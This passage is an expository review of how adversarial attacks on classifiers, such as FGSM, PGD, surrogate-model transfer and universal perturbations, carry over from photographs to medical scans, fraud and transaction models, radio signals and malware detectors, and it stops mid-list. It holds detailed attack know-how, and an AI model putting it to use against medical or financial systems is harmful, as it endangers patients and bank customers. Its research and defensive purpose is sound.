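# Transfer of adversarial attacks from computer vision to finance, medicine and communications

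## Adversarial examples and three meanings of transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known one started as a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, a neural network that classifies images, labelled correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixel values by the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The network then labelled the picture "gibbon" with high confidence, although a person sees no difference between the two versions.

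*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that gave adversarial examples their name, showed that an adversarial change has little in common with random noise. A classifier still got 51% of pictures of handwritten digits right when heavy random noise made them hardly readable to a person. A computed change about a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

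*Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) recounts that spam filters, intrusion detectors and fraud detectors were early targets of attacks on classifiers. Spammers were adding extra characters to their messages to get past the filters well before anyone attacked a deep network. Researchers developed the modern methods, which compute the change to the input from the mathematics of the model itself, mainly on images, and have since tried them on medical data, bank transactions and radio signals. A larger claim is that attacks known from vision could be used to fabricate financial transactions or falsify messages. How far the evidence supports this claim depends a good deal on what it means for an attack to "transfer".

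### What the attacker may change, knows and wants

These attacks happen after training, while the model is in use, and the attacker changes only the input. NIST, the US standards agency, calls them evasion attacks and lists them alongside poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data, and privacy attacks.

To define "slightly", researchers limit the size of the perturbation, which is the difference between the original input and the altered one. This limit is called the perturbation budget and is often written as epsilon (ε). Work on images usually limits the largest change to any single pixel value, and budgets of 10 or 16 are common on the standard scale from 0 to 255. Radio researchers prefer to limit the perturbation's total power. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, generalize the limit to a set S of allowed perturbations,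 which describes what the attacker can do. For images, they choose S to capture changes that leave the picture looking the same to a person. Visual similarity makes no sense for a bank record, and most of the difficulty of moving to finance lies in finding the right S.

A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the target model, including its weights, the numbers set during training. A black-box attack uses no knowledge of the model's internals. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box attackers who see the model's scores, those who see only its final answers, and those who see neither. An attacker who sees neither has to compute the attack on their own stand-in, called a surrogate model (or "substitute model" in some papers), and hope that it also works on the target.

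Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to build a surrogate using only the labels the target returned. They sent the target a small set of inputs and trained their own network on the resulting labels. They then made new inputs by moving the old ones in the directions in which their network's output changed most, used the target to label them, and retrained their network, repeating the process several times. A network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they computed on the surrogate. MetaMind's service had trained that network for the researchers themselves, but they had no access to its internals.

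Attacks can also be targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. When a model sorts photographs into a thousand classes, the targeted attack is much harder. Yuan and colleagues point out that the two are equivalent when a model only answers yes or no, because there is only one wrong answer. Fraud and default decisions are examples.

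Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each input. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that works on most inputs of a given kind. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such patterns by going through 10,000 photographs one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to change a photograph's label, they added the smallest extra change that would do so, then trimmed the result back to the budget. With a budget of 10 out of 255, they tested the patterns on 50,000 photographs not used to build them. The patterns changed 93.7% of the labels on the most vulnerable of six networks and 77.8% on the least vulnerable.

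### Two ways of computing an attack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, θ is the model's weights, and J is the loss, which grows as the model's answer moves away from y. Training adjusts θ to lower J, while the attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to raise J.

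To take the step, the attacker runs the picture through the model, computes J, and works backwards through the network to the gradient ∇ₓJ, which gives the rate at which J changes as each pixel value rises. The attacker keeps only the signs of the gradient and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction of its sign, however little that value affects J on its own. With ε at 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, a pixel value of 120 with a gradient of 0.0003 goes up to 121, and a neighbour at 87 with a gradient of −2.1 goes down to 86.

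Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π stands for projection, which moves any value outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. Suppose the budget is 16, the step size is 1.6, and a pixel's original value is 100, so it can range from 84 to 116. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point within the budget, which might put this pixel at 115. If the gradient for this pixel is positive, the step raises it to 116.6, and the projection returns it to 116. The attacker updates the other pixels in the same way, then computes a new gradient for the new picture and takes the next step. FGSM is the special case in which the attacker takes a single step from the original picture, with a step size equal to the budget.

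The extra steps fool the model under attack more often. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with a budget of 16. One step of FGSM fooled it on 49.2% of the pictures, and ten smaller steps from the original picture fooled it on 99.6%.

The same calculation is also used in a common defence, adversarial training, in which the developer computes adversarial examples while the model is learning and trains it to label them correctly. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, this cut one digit classifier's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues define the aim as choosing the weights θ that minimise the loss when the attacker picks the perturbation in S that maximises it. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for handwritten digits had an accuracy of more than 89%, but the one for small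 colour photographs had only 46%. The guarantee they seek also covers only perturbations in S, so a model defended against small changes to every pixel may still fail against other kinds of change.

### Why images are easy to attack

Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation that needs only a weighted sum. Take the simplest kind of model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If the attacker may change each input by at most ε, the best plan is to raise every input with a positive weight by ε and lower every input with a negative weight by the same amount, because then all the small effects push the score the same way. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the score moves by

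ε × m × n

The limit on each change stays the same however many inputs there are, but the total effect grows with their number.

With ε = 1/255 of an input's range and m = 0.01, the score of a 224 by 224 colour picture, which has 150,528 values (three per pixel), moves by about 5.9. If the model turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic curve, that is enough to take an answer from 5% to 95%. The score of a record with 30 fields moves by about 0.001, which no one would notice. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so if all the weights are equally large, they typically shift the picture's score by only about 0.015.

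This calculation only illustrates the argument. Weights differ between models, and a model with thirty inputs will normally put far more weight on each of them than one with 150,528. A fraudster can also change a field by more than 1/255 of its range, because nobody can tell from a payment of 40 euros that it might have been 60. Still, the attack on images relies on combining a very large number of tiny changes, and a short record has too few inputs for that. The attacker must instead make a few larger changes, and must be able to make them.

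For a linear model the argument is exact. FGSM raised the error of a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from white to black. The argument is weaker for deep networks, because it assumes that the network behaves like a weighted sum near the input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption on real networks and found it false. The original inputs and their FGSM versions lay in different linear regions, and the network's response changed slope more often along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM still works on deep networks, so the linear argument is probably best treated as an intuition about why having many inputs helps the attacker, and as only part of the cause.

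### Transfer between models, between datasets, and of a method

In most of the literature on images, "transfer" means that an adversarial example computed on one model, the surrogate, also fools another model, the target, that takes the same kind of input. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, measure it as the share of examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in their first paper on the subject, and found it even between networks that had learned from separate halves of a collection of digits. Many examples do not transfer, however. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a ten-step attack computed on ResNet-50 fooled that model on 99.6% of pictures, but fooled VGG-16, an older network of a broadly similar type, on 36.5% and ViT, which has a quite different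 architecture, on 7.5%. One of the stronger methods they tested, also computed on ResNet-50, fooled VGG-16 on 84.6% and ViT on 46.3%.

Transfer between datasets means that a perturbation, or a network that generates perturbations, learned on one dataset also works on another in the same format. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) trained a generator, a network that takes in a picture and outputs an altered one, on paintings. The generator was trained to fool VGG-16, a classifier of photographs. When it was then run on photographs with a perturbation budget of 10, its alterations changed VGG-16's classification of 99.6% of them. The rate was 99.0% for VGG-19, a closely related network, and 47.9% for ResNet-152, a less closely related one.

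Those generators were trained against a photograph classifier. A generator trained instead on chest X-rays, against a network that diagnoses pneumonia, changed the labels of between 21% and 41% of photographs, depending on the target. Random noise with the same limit on perturbation size changed 17% to 24%. The attack therefore transferred to some extent from X-rays to photographs, though on two of the three targets it beat noise by only about four percentage points. The experiment was possible because paintings, X-rays and photographs all reach the network as grids of pixel values.

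When a method transfers, the attacker reuses a procedure developed for images to compute new adversarial examples on another kind of data. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) attacked a network that identifies a radio signal's modulation, the scheme by which the signal carries its data. Each input is a stretch of signal represented by 256 numbers. Their attack follows the gradient, as FGSM does, and adds a search for the weakest perturbation that still causes an error.

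Attacks need more adaptation for bank data. Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, attacked models that read a client's purchase history. Each purchase has a code for the type of merchant, an amount and a time. The models represent each merchant code as an embedding, a point in a high-dimensional space, where a small step in the direction of the gradient makes sense. One version of the attack picks a purchase at random, moves its point by FGSM, and replaces the original code with the real merchant code whose point is nearest. Since a client can hardly rewrite past purchases, another version only adds new purchases at the end of the history.

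### Why a perturbation cannot move from a picture to a payment

An image perturbation cannot be applied directly to financial data. Gu and colleagues describe a perturbation as "of the same size as the input", so for the colour picture above it is an array of 150,528 small positive and negative numbers. A transaction has a merchant code, an amount and a time, and there is no rule for matching the numbers to these fields. Even if someone picked three of the numbers, adding, say, 0.004 to the merchant code for a grocery store would not give a valid code, and the numbers would still depend on the weights of a network trained on photographs. A universal perturbation has the same problems, because it is universal only across pictures.

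The procedure does transfer to other fields. An attacker can take a model that accepts transaction records, compute how its loss responds to changes in a record, take a step, and bring the result back into the allowed set. The PGD formula stays the same, but the allowed set S changes from perturbations too small to see to changes that the attacker can make and that keep the record valid. The attacker also needs a new surrogate model, and data for the new task to train it on. Papernot and colleagues note that even in a black-box attack, the attacker must know what kind of input the target takes and what kind of output it gives.

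Some financial and medical systems are an exception that matters in practice, because they take images as input. Yuan and colleagues mention face recognition at cash machines and on phones. Systems that read chest X-rays or cheques photographed for deposit are other examples. In these systems, a perturbation computed on one image model can in principle work directly on another. An attacker at a cash machine would want a targeted attack, which makes one face pass for a particular customer's, whereas an untargeted attack is enough to avoid recognition by a camera.

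### Evasion and fabrication

Evasion means getting a model to misjudge an input that the attacker submits or alters, as when a detector labels malware as harmless. Fabrication instead means creating a false record, payment or message that a person or system accepts as real.

The experiments on bank and radio data test evasion attacks. In the scheme of Fursov and colleagues, the attacker makes extra purchases to add transactions to the history. The shop is paid and the record of the sale is true, but the bank draws a wrong inference from it, for instance about whether the client will repay a loan. The radio attack of Sadeghi and Larsson makes a receiver misidentify the modulation of a signal. They do not show the receiver accepting a message that nobody sent. They conjecture that other deep-learning algorithms for radio may have the same weakness, which would mean more misjudged signals but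 would not imply that content can be forged.

The claim that attacks known from vision could be used to fabricate transactions or falsify messages therefore needs evidence of two things. First, the method must work on records and signals with a real attacker's limited knowledge of the target and limited control over the data. Second, the model's mistake must be enough, alone or with the attacker's other means, for a false payment or altered message to go through. A high success rate against a fraud detector is evidence only about the first, because the detector classifies payments rather than creating them.

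## Why an attack built on one model can fool another

An attacker outside a bank or hospital will rarely have the target model's weights, so they build the attack on a surrogate model. Wang and colleagues showed that the success of such attacks varies widely with the method and the target. Much of that variation depends on whether the surrogate and target respond to the same changes in the input, which a short calculation makes precise.

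### How much of the attack carries over

The attacker wants to raise the target's loss but has only the surrogate to work with. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what follows. Call the perturbation δ and the gradient of the target's loss g. As long as δ is small, the target's loss rises by about

δ · g

This is the dot product of the two: multiply the change in each input by the target's gradient for that input, and add up the results. The surrogate's gradient, ĝ, matters only because the attacker uses it to choose δ. Suppose the perturbation budget ε limits the total length of δ, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The best attack on the surrogate is then a step of length ε in the direction of ĝ, and it raises the target's loss by about

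ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient, and θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attack on the target would raise the loss by ε × ‖g‖, so cos θ is the share of that increase that the transferred attack achieves. The transferred attack has its full effect when the cosine is 1 and no effect when it is 0. If the cosine is negative, the attack pushes the target towards the right answer. FGSM limits the change to each input value instead of the total length of the change, so it needs a slightly different measure of alignment, but the reasoning is the same.

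Transfer is easy to check by hand for models that compute a weighted sum of four inputs and answer "yes" if it is above zero. The inputs are (0.1, 0.2, 0, 0), and the attacker wants a "no". The surrogate's weights are (1, 1, 1, 1), so the best attack on it lowers every input by ε.

| Weights | Score before | Score after, with ε = 0.1 | ε needed to change the answer | cos θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
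| (1, 1, 1, 1), the surrogate | 0.3 | −0.1 | above 0.075 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, −1) | 0.3 | 0.1 | above 0.15 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0.3 | 0.3 | no ε is enough | 0 |
| (2, 2, 2, −2), minus a constant 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | above 0.075 | 0.5 |

On the target with weights (1, 1, 1, −1), lowering the fourth input raises the score and cancels the effect of lowering one of the other three. The score falls only to 0.1, and the attacker needs an ε above 0.15 to change the answer. With weights (1, 1, −1, −1), the changes cancel completely, so the attack built on the surrogate never changes the target's score. That target is still no harder to attack than the surrogate, because an attacker who knew its weights could change its answer with an ε just above 0.075. Weights of (2, 2, 2, −2) give the same cosine as (1, 1, 1, −1), but the model responds twice as strongly to every change, so its answer flips at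 ε = 0.1.

In each case, the attacker needs a budget larger than the target's white-box minimum divided by cos θ. For the weights (1, 1, 1, −1), this threshold is 0.075 / 0.5 = 0.15. An attack can therefore transfer despite a low cosine if its budget is large enough.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that untargeted attacks on photographs transfer between networks even though, for most images, the networks' gradients are almost perpendicular, with cosines close to zero. This may be because the budget is much larger than a white-box attack on the target would need. Suppose that such an attack would need to change each pixel value by only half a unit on the 0 to 255 scale, and that the budget is 16. A cosine of about 0.03 would then be enough, which is still much larger than the 0.002 or so typical of two random directions in an image with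 150,528 values. The calculation assumes that the target's loss rises in a straight line over the whole step, which is doubtful for a deep network and a budget of 16, so it is safer to look at where the models' answers actually change.

### Decision boundaries that lie close together

A model's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer changes. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured how far apart the boundaries of different models lie. They trained three kinds of model on handwritten digits: logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. From each test digit they followed three straight lines, one toward an adversarial example, one toward a real digit from another class and one toward a random input. On each line, they compared the distances at which the models changed their answers.

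For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to either one, so an attack that goes slightly past the surrogate's boundary will usually cross the target's too. In one test between two neural networks, the average distance to the surrogate's boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, and the gap to the target's boundary was 0.32. For an adversarially trained target, the gap was 0.63. The attack could move the digit by up to 5, enough to cross both boundaries easily in either case. The gaps were much larger when the researchers computed the attack on the support vector machine.

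An attack can also cross the decision boundary in more than one direction. If the budget is five times the white-box minimum, any direction with a cosine of at least 0.2 to the target's gradient is enough under the straight-line approximation, and 25 such directions can all be at right angles to one another. Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled one simple digit network, of which about 25 also fooled a deeper one. Between two convolutional networks, the type more often used for images, an average of 15 directions fooled the first and about 2 of those also fooled the second.

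Two accurate models can both be easy to attack without sharing adversarial examples. To show this, Tramèr and colleagues first trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of attacks transferred between them. They then altered two pixels in the centre of every picture, so that the two had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. A quadratic model can multiply the two pixels and use the sign of the product to identify the digit, which a linear model cannot do. After retraining, both models were still easy to attack, but changing the signs of the central pixels fooled only the quadratic model, and the usual gradient attack fooled only the linear one.

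Attacks are likely to transfer between two models whose boundaries are close. The counterexample suggests that boundaries are close when the models rely on the same parts of the picture, because the attacks stopped transferring once the two models relied on different parts.

### Predictive features that people do not see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that models trained on similar data learn the same fragile features. It defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label on average, and robust if it stays useful after the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. Many features in photographs are useful but not robust. People do not notice them, but training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them. An attacker who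 alters an image so that such a feature indicates the wrong label can mislead any model that depends on it.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment that tested part of this explanation. The researchers took small colour photographs, picked a random class for each, and perturbed the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the picture with that class. To a person, the photographs look mislabelled, with dogs called cats and ships called frogs. But a new network trained only on them had good accuracy on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur with those classes in real photographs.

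Two replies narrow the claim. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features, and found that these could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that are quirks of one classifier, unrelated to the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. They claim that useful but fragile features are enough to make models vulnerable, even if there are other causes.

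Shared features seem the best explanation for why attacks transfer at all, and this explanation fits the counterexample of the 3s and 7s. If it is right, transfer should be more common between models that learned from the same data. Experiments on deepfake detectors, described below, support this.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on internal representations

Two models can use the same features but store them differently. This difference matters when an attacker changes a model's internal representation (the numbers inside it) instead of its input. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proves this with two networks that compute the same function. The second network stores the same information as the first in rotated coordinates, and its last layer reverses the rotation.

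Two networks can give the same output for every input even though the internal representation of one is a rotated version of the other's. An attack on the input then has the same effect on both. An attack that adds numbers to the internal representation does not, because the same position in the list of values stands for something else in the other network. If the rotation is random, the attack is as likely to help the second network as to harm it, and its effect there is typically about √(2/(πH)) times the size of its effect on the first, where H is the number of internal values. With 512 values, this is about 3.5%.

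They then trained ten copies of an image network that differed only in the random seed, and looked for a single perturbation that would make a network classify 20 pictures of one class as another chosen class. Perturbations of the pictures worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks that had not been attacked. Perturbations of the internal layers worked on the attacked networks but mostly failed on the others. Those applied to the first layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because the copies had not yet diverged much at that point. Allowing larger internal perturbations made the attacks stronger on the attacked network but did not help them transfer. In language models, attacks on internal values transferred when the two models' representations were closely aligned.

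An outsider can usually change only a model's input. The attack on purchase histories by Fursov and colleagues works inside the model, on the embeddings of merchant codes, but it ends with a real merchant code, so any other model that takes merchant codes as input will receive the same change.

### Which surrogates work best

Demontis and colleagues tested their formula on handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained the target on 5,900 digits and the surrogate on 5,900 different ones, and never queried the target. They compared six types of model, each in a simpler and a more complex version. The more closely the gradients of surrogate and target aligned, the closer the transferred attack came to being as effective as a white-box attack. Within each type, the more complex target had larger gradients and was easier to fool.

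Attacks built on simpler surrogates transferred better on average. Training a complex model on a fresh sample of the same data can change its loss considerably, so an attack may exploit a dip or ridge in the loss that exists only in the surrogate. A strongly regularised model, one trained with a penalty on large weights, has a smoother loss that varies less from one training set to another. Attacks computed on it need larger changes to the input but are more likely to work on other models. These attacks worked about as well when the surrogate had only a fifth of the training data.

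Decision trees suit records with a few fields. They have no gradient, so an attacker who wants to use a gradient needs a surrogate of another type. In the digit experiment, random forests, which combine many trees, were easy to fool through other models. One tree distinguished an 8 from a 9 by checking whether a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. In a second experiment, on Android malware detectors, the researchers could only add features to an app, and at most 30 of them. Random forests were much more robust there, because so few changes seldom affect enough of the trees. An attacker who can alter only a few fields of a payment may have the same problem.

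### Why a stronger attack may transfer worse

If an attack can exploit quirks of the surrogate, more computation on the surrogate may not help the attack fool other models, and may even make it less effective against them. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which used photographs, ten-step FGSM fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, about twice as often as single-step FGSM, but it fooled other networks less often. The single-step version fooled VGG-16 on 54.6% of pictures, against 36.5% for the ten-step version, and ViT on 11.9%, against 7.5%.

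An attack can be strong and still transfer. One variant in the benchmark takes ten steps but adds each new gradient to a running total of the earlier ones, which evens out sudden changes of direction. It fooled ResNet-50 on 99.9% of pictures and VGG-16 on 57.9%. Gu and colleagues describe another way to improve transfer, in which the attacker randomly resizes and pads the picture before computing each gradient. This makes it harder for the perturbation to depend on the exact position of a pixel in one network. Following the surrogate too closely seems to hurt transfer, and an attacker can use extra steps to avoid that.

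*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the same reversal for Windows malware. The target was a random forest that read 30 numerical features of a file, and the surrogate was a small neural network trained on the forest's outputs. Over eight budgets, FGSM's success rate on the forest averaged 36.6%, with a best result of 52.9%, while PGD's averaged 30.7%, with a best of 45.2%. The paper concludes that PGD overfits to the surrogate.

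Their figures do not establish this. The researchers also report a transfer score, which is the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the surrogate. Dividing the target success rate by this score gives a surrogate success rate of about 66% for both attacks at every budget, so there is no sign that PGD was the stronger attack on the surrogate. PGD's changes were also about 21% smaller in total length, which could partly explain its lower success rate on the forest. The experiment covers one pair of models, and the researchers altered only the lists of features without building files that would run, so it is at most weak evidence that the finding about photographs extends to other data.

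Single-step attacks were also more successful in older tests on commercial services. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked the image-recognition services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They tried 180 combinations of surrogate and attack, each on the same 200 photographs. On object recognition, the average misclassification rate was about 23% for Google, 19% for Baidu, 7% for Amazon and 6% for Alibaba. The rate for FGSM, a single-step attack, was about seven percentage points higher than for PGD, a multi-step attack.

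Mao and colleagues did not find that simpler surrogates were reliably better, and on object recognition the surrogate's depth made almost no difference. But they measured complexity by the number of layers and parameters, while Demontis and colleagues considered how smooth and stable the loss is. A deep network can have a smooth loss, so both results may be right. The services will have changed since 2022, so these rates are of historical interest only. They show that attackers who knew nothing about a commercial model's design or training data could sometimes fool it, though they usually failed.

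### What 60 deepfake detectors have in common

Most studies compare a handful of models that differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to know which difference matters. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) varies the differences systematically, using 60 networks trained to tell manipulated pictures of faces from real ones. The networks cover every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (earlier training either to recognise faces or to classify general photographs) and five sets of training data.

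They used each of the 60 detectors as a surrogate to alter 2,000 manipulated pictures, with a perturbation limit of 8 out of 255, and tested the results on the other 59, which gave 3,540 surrogate–target pairs. They ran both AutoAttack, a standard set of attack methods, and CW–EOT, which searches for a perturbation that still works after small random rotations, shifts and noise. Both attacks fooled the surrogate more than 99% of the time. On the other detectors, the average success rate was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW–EOT.

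The averages don't show the large differences between pairs. The table gives the number of percentage points by which the success rate rises when the surrogate and target share a property and the other properties stay fixed.

| What the two detectors share | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
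| Broad family of architecture only | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The effect of training data is consistent with models sharing features because they learned from the same examples. Pretraining has an effect even though the developers retrain the whole network for the new task, so some of the earlier sensitivities apparently remain. This could matter in medicine, where a developer may start from a public network. For AutoAttack, the architecture matters most. Mamede and colleagues suggest that the two attacks exploit different kinds of similarity, but this is a guess because they did not measure gradients or features.

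The design is limited because the researchers trained each combination only once, so they cannot separate its effect from chance variation between training runs. Many of the detectors were also mediocre on types of manipulation they had not been trained on. On a mixture of all types, the detectors ranked a random fake above a random real picture about 75% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.

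An attacker with several attempts does much better than the averages suggest. Mamede and colleagues also counted how often at least one altered version of a picture fooled the target, excluding surrogates that had the target's architecture or its full training data. The average was 64.5%. Each target had 30 or 40 eligible surrogates, and there were two attacks, so to match this rate an attacker would need to be able to submit up to 60 or 80 versions of each picture, or know which one would work.

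### How transfer rates mislead

Some published success rates include inputs that the target would have got wrong without any attack. The malware study is an example. The random forest misclassified 11.8% of files before Alevcan and colleagues changed anything, and their success rate is simply the share of altered files that it misclassified. If the files it had wrong stay wrong, then

published rate = e + (1 − e) × r

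where e is the original error rate and r is the share of correctly classified files that the attack flips. At the smallest budget FGSM had a published rate of 18.9%, which means that r is only about 8%. At the budget where FGSM did best, 52.9% becomes about 47%.

The formulas of Wang and colleagues and of Mao and colleagues can overstate an attack's success because they include inputs that the target already misclassified without the attack. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, one adversarially trained network misclassified between 39.7% and 40.8% of pictures under four attacks, while VGG-16 misclassified between 36.5% and 66.5% under the same attacks. The adversarially trained network was probably already wrong about many of the original pictures. Tramèr and colleagues, and Mamede and colleagues, avoid this problem by counting only inputs that the target first classified correctly.

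Transfer rates with different denominators are not comparable. Suppose an attack fools the surrogate on 50 of 100 pictures, and 40 of those 50 also fool the target. Gu and colleagues count only the pictures that fool the surrogate, so their rate would be 80%, but an attacker who submits all 100 may fool the target with only 40.

Averaging transfer rates over pairs of dissimilar detectors can understate the risk. A detector that looks safe at an average of 7.2% may be much more vulnerable to an attacker who happens to use the same architecture. For AutoAttack, the average rate between detectors with the same architecture was between 21% and 32%. Using only the best result from many surrogates overstates the risk unless the attacker can make that many attempts.

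Laboratory studies can also make transfer look easier by giving the surrogate and target the same training data. Gupta and colleagues used ten image networks with the same architecture and training data, which suited their comparison but would overstate an outsider's chances. Demontis and colleagues used separate training sets, which is more realistic, although both sets came from one collection of digits. Someone attacking a bank's model would probably have to use records from other customers, another country or another year.

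### What to check in other domains

Even a black-box attacker must know what kind of input the target takes. This is a mild assumption for images, because the input is the pixels. A fraud model may take quantities that the bank calculates from an account's history, such as the average payment over the past month. An outsider may not know which quantities the model uses, and a surrogate built without one of them cannot provide a gradient for it.

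Transfer also depends on where the surrogate's data comes from. An attacker who can use public data or a public pretrained network has a better chance of finding the features the target uses. The attacker can also train the surrogate on the target's answers, but collecting thousands of them, or trying many versions of one input, may be slow, expensive or conspicuous. A website that checks pictures might accept 80 attempts, while a bank may block a card after a few suspicious payments.

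Outside images, the perturbation budget may not be large enough to make up for poor alignment between the two models. For example, if a loan applicant can change only three fields, each within limits, an attack that keeps half of its white-box effect may fail. Rounding the changed fields to valid values can weaken it further. A test that changes only the numbers a model reads, without producing a file, payment or signal that has those numbers, doesn't show whether an attacker could carry out the attack.

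## From photographs to medical scans and heart recordings

Medicine is the field closest to the work on photographs, because scans are also images and many developers start from a network already trained to classify ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. An attacker who has the model's weights can use FGSM or PGD unchanged. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) describes early attacks that cut the accuracy of medical image classifiers from above 87% to almost zero. Results vary much more when attacks are transferred from another model.

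### What the cross-dataset generator could fool

The abstract of *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* reports success rates of up to about 99%, with a perturbation budget of 10 out of 255, for generators trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images. The experiments support this figure for paintings and cartoons, but generators trained on medical images had far lower rates at that budget.

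To train a generator, the researchers pass a picture through it, limit every change to the budget, and give the original and altered pictures to a classifier with fixed weights. They then adjust the generator to widen the gap between the classifier's scores for the two versions. The loss usually depends only on the altered picture's score. In one test against VGG-16, using the gap instead raised the success rate from 79.2% to 87.0%. Once trained, the generator can alter a new picture in a single pass, without computing a gradient for it.

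The tests on VGG-19 suggest that the surrogate matters more than the training pictures. With paintings as training pictures and a budget of 10, the success rate was 99.0% with VGG-16 as the surrogate, 85.9% with ResNet-152 and 47.1% with the pneumonia network. Replacing the paintings with chest X-rays lowered the pneumonia network's rate only slightly, to 40.8%. The generator trained on X-rays reached 88% with a budget of 32, but noise of that size changed 61%.

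Every network attacked in these tests classified photographs, so the tests do not show that a generator trained on paintings or photographs would fool a medical model.

### Photographs as a substitute for scans

Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, reasoned that a network pretrained on photographs changes fairly little when retrained on scans, so it should still react to patterns found with photographs. They used 100,000 photographs to build universal perturbations for ImageNet-pretrained networks that classify skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For each photograph, they computed an FGSM step on the medical network and added it to the perturbation.

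On an Inception V3 network, the finished patterns changed about 80% of the answers for skin lesions and about 50% for chest X-rays. Their total length, as defined earlier, was 4% of an average image's. For retinal scans, patterns at 8% changed 40% to 60% of the answers. The same group had earlier built such patterns from medical images, in Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*. Those changed 92% of the answers for skin lesions and 82% for X-rays at 4%, and 70% for retinal scans at 6%. An attacker can therefore use photographs instead of medical images, but the attack changes fewer answers.

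The 50% figure for X-rays understates the attack's effect. Under attack, the network called most pictures normal, so it missed most of the pneumonia cases. It still classified the healthy patients correctly, and they made up half of the test pictures.

This attacker needs the medical model but no scans, because each step uses the model's gradient. That is realistic if a hospital uses a model that anyone can download. Minagi and colleagues did not try a full reversal of the generator experiment, which would compute the perturbation on a photograph classifier and apply it to a medical one. They found that their patterns still worked to some extent, but less well, on medical networks that had started from random weights instead of ImageNet weights.

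### Shared pretraining

An attacker who cannot see the target may still guess that it started from ImageNet, and can start the surrogate from the same weights. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, measured how much this helps. They used three public collections:

- 88,702 photographs of the back of the eye, labelled for diabetic retinopathy
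- 112,120 chest X-rays, labelled for 14 kinds of finding
- 327,680 small images of lymph-node tissue, labelled for whether cancer had spread there

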